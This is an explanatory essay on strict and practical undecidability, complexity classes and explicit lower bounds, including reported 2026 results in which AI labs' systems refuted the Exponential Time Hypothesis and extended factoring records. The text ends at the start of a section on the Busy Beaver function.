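# Practical undecidability: questions that have definite answers nobody can feasibly compute, and what this means for verifying learned systems

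## What it means for a question to be decidable, undecidable or out of reach

A yes-or-no question is practically undecidable if it has a definite answer but no available procedure can find it within stated limits on time, memory and energy. One example is whether White can force a win from the opening position of chess. The rules determine the answer, and a search through every line of play would find it, but that search is far too long for any computer.

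Practical undecidability takes its name from a stricter idea. In the 1930s logicians proved that for some classes of question no procedure, however slow, gives the right answer every time. These classes are undecidable in the strict sense. From the 1960s, computational complexity theory studied how much time and memory it takes to answer the questions that a procedure can answer in principle. Practical undecidability covers those that would take too much of either to answer in practice, together with individual open questions that neither theory classifies. People often confuse practical with strict undecidability, which seriously weakens arguments about what anyone can prove about a program or a trained neural network.

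### Algorithms and decision problems

An algorithm is a method that a person or a machine can follow step by step, without judgement, and that stops after finitely many steps. To prove something about all algorithms, mathematicians need an exact definition, and the usual one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads one cell, and a fixed table determines what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. It halts when the table has no entry for its current state and the symbol it is reading.

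The claim that a Turing machine can carry out every possible algorithm is a thesis rather than a theorem, because the everyday notion of an algorithm has no exact definition to use in a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the main evidence for it: Turing machines, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and the general recursive functions look nothing alike, yet they compute exactly the same functions, as do many later models.

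A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem with one question for every number. Restricting answers to yes and no loses little generality. The newsletter essay *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* recasts addition as the question whether x + y = z, and anyone who can answer that for every z can add. A decision problem is decidable if one algorithm stops on every input with the correct answer. A single working program is enough to show that a problem is decidable, but showing that it is undecidable requires ruling out every possible program.

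### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is to determine, for any program p and input x, whether p ever stops when run on x. Suppose an algorithm H could do this correctly for every p and x. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H answers yes, q enters an endless loop, and if H answers no, q stops at once. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H answers that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such algorithm exists.

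Textbooks credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, agree only with qualifications, because Turing designed the machines in his 1936 paper to run forever and the paper never uses the word "halt". Turing proved that no algorithm decides whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

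Running a program can show that it halts, but if it has not stopped yet, no amount of waiting can show that it will run forever. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, point out that testing has the same limitation for safety properties. A test run can reveal that a program divides by zero, but in general no run, however long, can establish that it never will.

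Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute: no algorithm can decide such a property for arbitrary programs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. What a program computes is determined by which inputs it accepts, rejects or runs on forever, not by how its text looks or how fast it is. Whether a program correctly adds two numbers is therefore undecidable, while whether it contains three if-statements or finishes within ten steps is decidable.

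The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a property holds for some program s but not for a program that loops on every input. (If it holds for the looping program, the same argument works for the property's opposite.) For any program p and input x, we can write a program r that first runs p on x, discards the result, and then does exactly what s does. If p halts on x, r computes the same thing as s, so it has the property. If p does not halt on x, r loops on every input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide whether any program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

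Engineers regularly face undecidable questions when they check code against MISRA C, a set of coding rules for the programming language C that manufacturers of cars and other safety-critical products use. Bagnara and colleagues count 37 undecidable rules among its 158. A tool that checks one of those 37 has to miss some violations, raise some false alarms or sometimes answer "don't know".

A specification states exactly what property a system should have, and a verifier is a procedure that reports whether a given system meets a given specification. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that fails its specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. For an undecidable property, no verifier that always stops can be both sound and complete over all programs. Such a verifier can still be both over a restricted class of programs, and most of the useful work in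 the field consists of finding these classes.

### Why a single question is never undecidable

Only a problem with infinitely many instances can be undecidable. Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is decidable, because either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer. Perhaps nobody can tell which, but decidability requires only that a correct algorithm exist. The same is true of any finite list of yes-or-no questions. A thousand such questions have 2^1000 possible tables of answers, one of which is right, and a program that looks up its answers in that table decides the whole list.

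The same argument works for some infinite families of questions. Bagnara and colleagues use the decimal expansion of pi as an example: given a number n, does the expansion contain at least n fives in a row? Either pi contains runs of fives of every length, and the answer is always yes, or there is a longest run, of some length k, and the answer is yes only when n is at most k. A one-line program gives the correct answers in either case, by always printing "yes" in the first and comparing n with k in the second. The problem is therefore decidable, although when Bagnara and colleagues wrote, nobody knew which case holds or what k would be. The argument fails if the question asks for *exactly* n fives in a row, because the answers might then switch between yes and no in a pattern that no algorithm reproduces.

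One fixed program can still generate an undecidable problem if its inputs have no limit. Davis's 1958 version of the halting problem concerned a single machine and all its possible starting situations. Hamkins and Nenu note that when the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any other program supplied as data, this problem is as hard as the general halting problem. So it matters whether someone is asking about one program on one input or wants a method that answers the question for every input the program could receive.

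Programmers routinely establish in advance that particular programs will halt, and some restricted ways of writing programs guarantee it. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* reports that people often wrongly take undecidability to mean that this is impossible.

Halting is decidable for every real computer, because none has an infinite tape. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^n states. If it is still running after 2^n steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so running it for that long settles whether it halts. *Coping with Undecidability*, an online essay, starts from the suspicion that this makes undecidability irrelevant. In the attached discussion, its writer concedes that the number of states grows exponentially, which is also why nobody can solve chess. A memory of 50 bytes, enough for about half a line of text, already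 has about 2.6 × 10^120 states, so the method is useless in practice.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory measures how many steps or memory cells an algorithm uses on inputs of length n, normally in the worst case, which is the hardest input of each length. The typical case, meaning inputs drawn from some stated source, can take far fewer steps or much less memory. Five classes of decision problem recur below. Their definitions follow the Stanford entry and, for the last class, the University of Virginia's *Theory Lecture 17 20*.

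- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, within c·n^k steps for fixed numbers c and k.
- NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a certificate: a proof or witness of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
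- EXPTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves within 2^(n^k) steps, for some fixed k.
- EXPSPACE allows the same quantity of memory cells, again with no limit on time.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, illustrates NP with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The certificate is a list of 300 names, which can be checked by looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

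Each class in the list contains the ones before it. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a variant of the halting argument to prove that enough extra time always lets algorithms solve more problems, so P is smaller than EXPTIME. A companion theorem about memory separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE. The encyclopedia records no proof that any two neighbouring classes in the list differ. Computational Complexity still described the question of whether P and NP, the most famous pair, differ as open on 3 December 2026.

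A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast translation that turns every question of X into a question of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would give one for X. This lets us compare two problems without knowing exactly how much computation either one needs. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 proved that SAT is complete for NP. Tens of thousands of other problems have since turned out to be equivalent to SAT, including the clique problem when the size of the group is part of the input.

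### What counts as feasible

Complexity theorists conventionally treat a problem as feasible when it lies in P, as Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in 1965. The convention has held up because any reasonable model of a computer gives the same class P, and because most of the problems that people routinely solve at scale are in it.

But this convention doesn't always match what a person with a computer can do. An algorithm that takes 2^1000·n steps counts as feasible, and so does one that takes n^1000. In the Facebook search, with the group size fixed at 300, trying every group takes roughly n^300 steps. This is a polynomial, so the problem is formally in P, but a network of three billion people contains more than 10^2200 such groups. Conversely, an algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as infeasible, yet it takes fewer steps than an n^2 algorithm on inputs of up to about 50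 million symbols. The convention is also based only on the worst case, while many instances of SAT that arise in practice are easy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* collects the usual replies. One is that hardly any known problem in P has resisted efforts to bring the constant below 1000 and the exponent below 7. The reply to the worry about small exponentials rests partly on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some fixed c above zero. Two papers refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so that part of the reply no longer holds.

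A physical limit on computation avoids these problems because it is a specific number. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives an order-of-magnitude estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits since it began. The Margolus–Levitin theorem of quantum mechanics limits a physical system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this to the energy of all matter within the cosmic horizon, roughly ρc^2 × (ct)^3 for matter density ρ, speed of light c and age of the universe t. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total, ρc^5t^4/ħ. The figure of 10^90 bits comes from the maximum entropy of the same matter, and it rises to about 10^120 if gravity can also store information. Lloyd estimates that all man-made computers had performed around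 10^31 operations by about 2001.

There are 2^400 ways to assign values to 400 true-or-false variables, slightly more than 10^120, so trying them one at a time would exceed Lloyd's limit on operations. But a cleverer algorithm might solve the same problem in a second. A physical limit therefore rules out solving a problem only when combined with a proof that every method is too slow.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much asymptotic running time and practical feasibility can differ. The new kind of algorithm runs in time 2 raised to a power of order n·log log n/√(log n). That power grows only slightly more slowly than n, but this is enough for a refutation. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, keeping the main terms, that no algorithm of this design gains anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.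 A formula that large could not be written down in a universe of 10^90 bits. The result is a landmark in the theory, but it doesn't help anyone solve an actual formula.

### Practical undecidability and its three kinds

In the definition of practical undecidability, an "available" procedure is one that people possess, have reason to trust and have the resources to run. The word is needed because some trivial program prints the right answer to any single question, so an algorithm always exists. Whether a question is practically undecidable therefore depends on the budget and, often, on the date. Practical undecidability comes in three kinds, which differ in how strong the reason is for thinking that no such procedure will be found.

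The strongest reason to consider a question out of reach is a proof that every algorithm for the problem needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or circuitry, called a lower bound. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that a version of Go on boards of any size is complete for EXPTIME, and because P is smaller than EXPTIME, no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. But this kind of bound describes how the required time grows with the size of the board, and any single size has finitely many positions, so some table contains all the answers. To apply to a particular size, a lower bound needs explicit constants.

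Much more often the lower bound is only an assumption. Nobody has proved that SAT lacks a fast algorithm, but after decades of failed attempts to find one, researchers assume that none exists and derive the hardness of other problems from that assumption. In the autumn of 2026, new algorithms refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds and perhaps thousands of published lower bounds depended. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing it with a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove this conjecture equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict that claim.

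Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications suffices to calculate the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign turned into a plus. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal research model of the AI company Anthropic proved this lower bound, with a computer-checked proof. The result does not settle P versus NP.

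The third kind is a single question that no known method settles. No lower bound applies, since one question has no growth rate, so one can report only that people have tried and failed as of a given date. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, belonged to this group until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). P versus NP still belongs to it, as does the behaviour of some very small programs. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that prints a digit each time it finds another pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two. The program prints forever if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs, which was an open question when they wrote in 2024.

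Confusingly, logicians also use "undecidable" for a single statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. *Coping with Undecidability* reproduces a dispute in which such a statement comes up. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger holds that the halting problem is meaningless because it quantifies over infinitely many numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies with a machine that lists all proofs from the standard ZF axioms of set theory and halts if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but the axioms cannot prove this. Yet the claim that it runs forever is a prediction about an actual program, and an observer could in principle see that prediction fail. Aaronson contrasts it with the claim that the machine "tastes like chicken", which he considers meaningless. His reply seems right, and it separates practical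 undecidability from vagueness. The question of whether a program is well behaved is vague until somebody supplies a specification, and no amount of computing power can make up for the lack of one.

Missing data is a different obstacle. Nobody can say whether it rained on a particular hillside on a particular day ten thousand years ago, because the evidence is gone, and a faster computer would not bring it back. Someone at Facebook looking for the 300 mutual friends has all the relevant data on disk, in the friendship graph, but the answer is still out of reach because computing it is infeasible.

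## Problems that have an algorithm but no fast one

For some decidable problems, every algorithm is provably slow. A simple example is the bounded halting problem, which is to decide whether a program M stops on an input x within k steps, where k is written in binary. It is decidable because anyone can run M on x for k steps and see whether it stops. But a short binary number can represent a huge number of steps. The number 2^100 has only 101 binary digits, and a computer that executes a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to run that many steps.

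### Turning a fast decider against itself

No program can avoid the run by correctly predicting the answer to every bounded halting question in at most √k steps once k is large. Suppose a program D could. The following construction makes D give a wrong answer.

1. Write a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input. If the text has m symbols, q asks D whether p, when given its own text, stops within 2^m steps. Writing 2^m in binary takes only a one and m zeros.
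2. If D answers yes, q enters an endless loop. If D answers no, q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own text, so that m is now the length of q. D takes at most 2^(m/2) steps, so q has its answer long before step 2^m. If q is too short for this to hold, pad it with instructions that do nothing.
4. If D answered that q stops within 2^m steps, q loops forever. If D answered that it does not, q has already stopped. D is wrong in both cases.

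The same argument rules out any D that answers early enough for q to use the answer before step 2^m, so no method can be much faster than running M. Giving D a list of exceptions doesn't help, because padding yields infinitely many versions of q. The input q gives D is about 3m symbols long, and D takes close to 2^m steps to answer it, so D's running time grows exponentially with the length of its input.

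Bounded halting is therefore outside P. It is also complete for EXPTIME. If a program solves some problem within 2^(n^c) steps on inputs of length n, we can modify the program to loop forever instead of answering no. The original program then answers yes on x exactly when the modified one halts on x within k = 2^(n^c) steps, and k takes only about n^c digits to write in binary. Both results depend on writing k in binary. If k is written as k strokes, the problem is in P, because the input is at least k symbols long and simulating k steps takes time polynomial in that length.

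Replacing 2^m with another time limit t gives the time hierarchy theorem. For any limit t that a machine can compute within t steps, some problem has an algorithm that takes slightly more than t steps but none that takes only t. The extra steps are needed to run one program inside another while counting its steps. Hartmanis and Stearns needed t^2 steps in 1965, and Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about t·log t a year later. So some problems can be solved in n^3 steps but not in n^2, and some can be solved in 2^n steps but not in any polynomial number. East Carolina University's *Exponential Time* points out that in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, at least one class must therefore be strictly larger than the one before it. Most researchers think NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME all are.

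### Addition, finite sets and counters

Logicians found that some problems they had studied for other reasons are also provably slow to solve, so this slowness is not limited to artificial questions about programs, such as bounded halting.

Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about the natural numbers that use addition, equality, "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number", but no multiplication. For example, it can state that every number above 7 is a sum of threes and fives, which is true. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave an algorithm that decides whether any such statement is true. Adding multiplication makes the problem undecidable. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved, in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, that every algorithm for Presburger arithmetic takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, where c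 is a positive constant.

Their proof uses bounded halting. Although the language has no multiplication sign, a formula can define multiplication for numbers up to a certain size. Fischer and Rabin build these formulas in stages. At each stage, quantifiers let one copy of the previous formula replace several, so the formula's length grows by a fixed amount while the limit on the numbers is squared. After n stages the limit reaches 2^(2^n), and an argument about remainders on division by primes raises it to about 2^(2^(2^n)). A number that large has around 2^(2^n) binary digits, enough to record each step of a machine's run for a doubly exponential time. A short sentence can therefore state that a given machine stops within that time, so a fast method for deciding such sentences would also decide bounded halting quickly.

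Fischer and Rabin also proved that, for any workable set of axioms for addition, some true sentences of length n have no proof shorter than 2^(2^(cn)) symbols. Human insight therefore can't make up for the slowness of mechanical search on these sentences, because a proof found by insight would still have to be written out at that length.

The weak second-order theory of one successor (WS1S) has even less arithmetic. Its only operation is the step from one number to the next, but its variables can also stand for finite sets of numbers. "Every non-empty finite set has a largest member" is a WS1S sentence. A finite set can be written as a string of zeros and ones, with a one at each position whose number is in the set. Around 1960 J. Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot used this to translate each sentence into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string once from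 left to right. Each switch between "for every" and "there is" can make the number of states exponentially larger. With many switches, the number of states can become a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows with the length of the sentence. Albert Meyer proved in the early 1970s that no algorithm can decide every WS1S sentence in time bounded by a tower of fixed height.

The reachability problem for vector addition systems takes even longer to solve. Such a system has several counters, none of which may fall below zero, and a finite list of moves, each of which changes the counters by fixed amounts. For example, the counters could record how many processes in a computer are waiting, how many are running and how many hold a lock. The problem asks whether some sequence of moves leads from one given setting of the counters to another. Ernst Mayr found an algorithm in 1981. Richard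 Lipton had shown in 1976 that any algorithm needs at least exponential memory, but for four decades nobody knew how much more was necessary.

The time needed to answer this question grows like the Ackermann function, a result that Jérôme Leroux and, independently, Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski completed in 2021. Repeated doubling gives exponentials, repeated exponentiation gives towers of exponentials, and so on; the Ackermann function applies roughly the n-th operation in this list to the number n. The problem is much easier if each counter only has to reach *at least* its target value. Charles Rackoff showed in 1978 that exponential memory is then enough.

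### A bound for sentences of 610 symbols

As stated, none of these theorems shows that a sentence short enough to fit on a page is hard to decide. The constant c in the bound for Presburger arithmetic is specified only as positive. If it were 0.001, the bound for a sentence of 610 symbols would be about three steps. A table of the answers for all sentences that fit on a page also exists, as it does for Go on a board of fixed size.

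Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer dealt with both points in the case of WS1S. The result was in Stockmeyer's doctoral thesis of 1974, and the two published it in 2002 as *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*. They count gates in a circuit, where each gate combines two bits into one. Any circuit that correctly decides every WS1S sentence of up to 610 symbols, they proved, has at least 10^125 gates. Even with gates the size of a proton, it would not fit in the known universe. (Today's figure for the radius of the observable universe, about 46 billion light-years, is larger than the one in use then. With it, the two volumes come out about equal, which still leaves no room for wires.)

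The proof starts by counting the 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions of m bits. There are fewer circuits with under about 2^m/m gates, so some function needs a circuit at least that large. This argument shows that hard functions exist without identifying one. WS1S can describe a specific one, the first function in some fixed ordering that no small circuit computes, because finite sets can encode whole circuits and whole tables of values. For any string x of m bits, a short sentence can state that this function has the value "yes" at x. A circuit that decides all such sentences must therefore be large, because a little rewiring turns it into a circuit for the hard function. Stockmeyer and Meyer then had to make the sentences extremely short, so that the bound would already take effect at 610 symbols.

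A circuit for one input length can have anything built into it, including the results of centuries of earlier computation, so the bound rules out a table of answers as well as every current or future algorithm. The bound also applies to software, because a program that runs for t steps can be converted into a circuit with not many more than t gates. Any program small enough to store would need close to 10^120 steps on at least one of these sentences, which is about Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe could have performed in its history. Stockmeyer and Meyer extended the result to circuits that use random bits, so randomness doesn't help much either.

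The bound applies to a single device that must decide every sentence up to that length. Particular sentences may be easy, and existing software decides many longer WS1S formulas that engineers write.

Bounds with explicit constants remain rare. In November 2026, Computational Complexity reports, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices with a circuit of arithmetic operations takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. This gives a number for every size of matrix, such as about 2.8 million for n = 1,000. Matrix multiplication is feasible, and the theorem leaves open whether circuits that work on individual bits could do better.

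### Early statements of the gap

Kurt Gödel described the difference between having an algorithm and having a usable one in a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before complexity theory existed. He considered a machine that takes a logical formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Such a machine exists, since it can try every string of up to n symbols. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n^2, he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, despite the undecidability results. One could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further. In modern terms, the problem is NP-complete when n is written as n strokes, so Gödel was close to asking whether P equals NP.

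Aaronson mentions in *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP* that John Nash had raised nearly the same question a year earlier, in a handwritten 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency. Nash was concerned with codes, and he conjectured that for most sufficiently complicated ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the length of the key.

Rabin's 1974 paper for the congress of the International Federation for Information Processing, *Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence*, presented results such as the Presburger bound as obstacles to programs that prove theorems. Deciding sentences about addition alone can take doubly exponential time, so a general theorem prover for richer mathematics certainly cannot be fast on everything. The bound is less convincing as an impediment to *artificial* intelligence in particular, because the same theorem puts a lower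 bound on the length of proofs, and human mathematicians need proofs too. They manage without deciding every sentence of a given length, and a machine can do the same.

### Why nobody has proved that P differs from NP

Most claims that a problem has no fast algorithm rest on an assumption, usually that P differs from NP. Fortnow, who believes they differ, wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine. He also points out that the formal answer might not match what is feasible in practice. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while existing software handles the cases people care about.

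In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why the self-defeating program q is not enough to settle whether P equals NP. They considered programs that can all call the same oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers some fixed family of questions in one step. The argument that ruled out D still works, whatever the oracle answers. But P equals NP with one choice of oracle and not with another, so an argument that works with every oracle cannot settle the question.

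Valiant's conjecture about the permanent was a possible way around this, and part of the November 2026 proof did use diagonalisation. The proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs arithmetic circuits of size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. Fortnow explains that the step to P and NP is still missing because arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computers. Random numbers give a quick test of whether an arithmetic circuit always outputs zero, while the corresponding test for circuits made of "and" and "or" is NP-complete.

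### The hypothesis that fell

The assumption that P differs from NP is too weak for many purposes. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, but not one that takes n^(log n) steps. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2^n steps, and researchers have gradually reduced the 2 to about 1.31. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, which states that for some fixed c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Refuting it would require a faster algorithm for every such c, though it could in principle be a different algorithm each time, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains.

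On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released *The Exponential Time Hypothesis Is False* and Anthropic released *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Each paper gives a single algorithm that, for every constant c > 1, takes fewer than c^n steps once the number of variables n is large enough. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm uses no randomness, needs only polynomial memory and counts all satisfying assignments exactly.

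*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm turns the counting of assignments into a sum over a network of K nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits and every node has a table indexed by the strings it shares. Evaluating the sum by brute force takes 2^S steps, where S is the total number of shared bits. The algorithm rewrites the condition that two nodes agree on their shared string as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which can be evaluated quickly in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure. If the evaluation takes 2^(eS) steps, each round squares K and divides e by √2. After j rounds the logarithm of K has grown by a factor of 2^j and e has shrunk by a factor of 2^(j/2), so e falls in proportion to 1/√(log K). This produces the √(log n) in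 the running time. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that thins out the formula's clauses.

Because e declines so slowly, the algorithm beats other methods only on formulas too large to write down. According to Anthropic's paper, its bound improves on trying every assignment only for formulas with more than 2^8000 clauses. It overtakes the best earlier algorithms at 2^33858 clauses for counting solutions of sparse formulas with as many clauses as variables, and at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables for general 3-SAT. *Lowered crossover points* reduces these thresholds to about 2^420 clauses and 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. OpenAI's algorithm has a higher threshold in the sparse case, estimated at 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses. Better constants will not bring the thresholds down to practical sizes, because they are high due to the slow decline of e. Fortnow predicts that no version of the method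 will ever beat the search technique used in today's SAT solvers.

### Which hardness results survive

GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 published papers assumed the hypothesis. The examples in the table show that what has happened to each result depends on what it assumed. ETH is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, SETH is its strong version, which was refuted along with it, and SH is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the proposed replacement.

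| Claim | Basis | Standing now |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded halting, Presburger arithmetic and WS1S have no polynomial-time algorithm | Diagonalisation | Proved |
| SAT, 3-colouring and travelling salesman have no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| A planar graph with n points needs about 2^(√n) steps to test for a round tour of all points | ETH | Slightly weaker version holds under SH |
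| Finding k mutual friends among n people takes n to a power proportional to k | ETH | Support lost |
| Finding two perpendicular vectors among n takes about n^2 steps | SETH | Support lost |
| Independent Set on n points takes 2^(cn) steps | ETH | False |
| Cluster Editing takes 2^(ck) steps for k changes | ETH | False |

Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post of 28 October on Computational Complexity, that refuting an assumption doesn't by itself refute the conclusions drawn from it. For several problems, however, the new algorithms do refute the conclusion. One is Independent Set, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network with no links among them. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists it among the problems that also get a subexponential algorithm, because they translate into 3-SAT without adding many variables.

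Cluster Editing asks whether at most k additions and removals of links can turn a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that the problem could be solved in time 2^(o(k)) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, but other researchers showed that the conjecture was false if the hypothesis held. The known translations into 3-SAT produced formulas too large for the new algorithms to help directly. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) showed how to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing, and so proved the conjecture.

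The new running time doesn't help with other problems because they don't fit into so few variables. For example, a problem on n points may require the solution to be connected, meaning that one can walk between any two chosen points without leaving the chosen set. *Monotone Local Search* notes that the natural way to express this in a logical formula takes about n·log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time becomes roughly n·√(log n)·log log n, so the algorithm is slower than trying all 2^n subsets. Travelling salesman and subset sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target, run into a similar obstacle. According to Fortnow, their best running times are still roughly 2^n and 2^(n/2).

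Most of the remaining results need only a small correction, for which Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule. If a fast translation turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of size about s^b, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out any algorithm for those instances that runs in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps, where N is the size of the instance and ε is any fixed number above zero. Round tours in planar graphs have b = 2, so the old exponent √N becomes N^(1/2−ε). The new rule loses logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it can't be used to distinguish 2^N from 2^(N·log N). In case this hypothesis turns out to be false too, Brunner and colleagues list weaker ones that could replace it, ending with P ≠ NP.

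Whether to trust any of these depends partly on how such assumptions have fared, and in 2026 they fared poorly. In a post of 1 November on Computational Complexity, Gasarch counts four favourite hardness assumptions, of which AI systems proved one and refuted three within weeks. The three refuted were the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n^2 steps, and the belief that finding all shortest routes in a network takes about n^3. The new exponents for the last two are 1.9992 and 2.9995. On a list of a billion numbers, the first of these exponents saves less than 2 per cent, even ignoring overhead.

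The post includes notes that Gasarch wrote two years earlier, when he believed all three. In them, he argued that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and he found this a more compelling reason to doubt that one exists than the many failed attempts to find one. He offered no comparable argument for the other three assumptions. That difference is a good reason to keep relying on P ≠ NP. The experts were not unanimous about the Exponential Time Hypothesis either. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) carries an Agence France-Presse interview in which Ryan Williams of MIT said he had long doubted the hypothesis in public and felt vindicated.

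### How far actual computations reach

None of these refutations changed what anyone can compute today. Other advances in 2026 did, on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. Much of the cryptography in use depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. From 2020, the largest number publicly factored from the standard challenge series had 829 binary digits. In September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the record rose to 862 and then to 896. The people responsible used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

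The number field sieve, the method behind such records, has a known formula for its running time. By that formula, factoring a number with 896 binary digits takes about seven times the work of factoring one with 829. A number with 2,048 binary digits, a common size for keys, would take some 30 billion times the work of one with 896. Better engineering made about seven times as much work feasible, and without a new algorithm, reaching 2,048 digits would require more than a dozen further gains of that size.

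A single new algorithm can greatly extend what is feasible to compute. HAWK was a candidate digital signature scheme meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that cuts the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and released code that carries it out. For the two larger versions, the estimates fall from 2^150 to 2^108 elementary operations and from 2^288 to 2^182 (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack still takes exponential time, and breaking either of the larger versions remains infeasible.

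## Very small programs whose behaviour nobody can settle

For some programs that fit on a single line of text, nobody has a method guaranteed to determine whether they ever stop, however long the method runs. By contrast, a known method would factor a 2,048-bit number given enough time. Whether a particular program stops is a single question, so no lower bound applies to it. The best-studied cases come from the Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

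### The Busy Beaver function

In the Busy Beaver game, every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, starts on a tape filled with zeros. Some of these machines halt and the rest run forever. The value S(n), which many writers call BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

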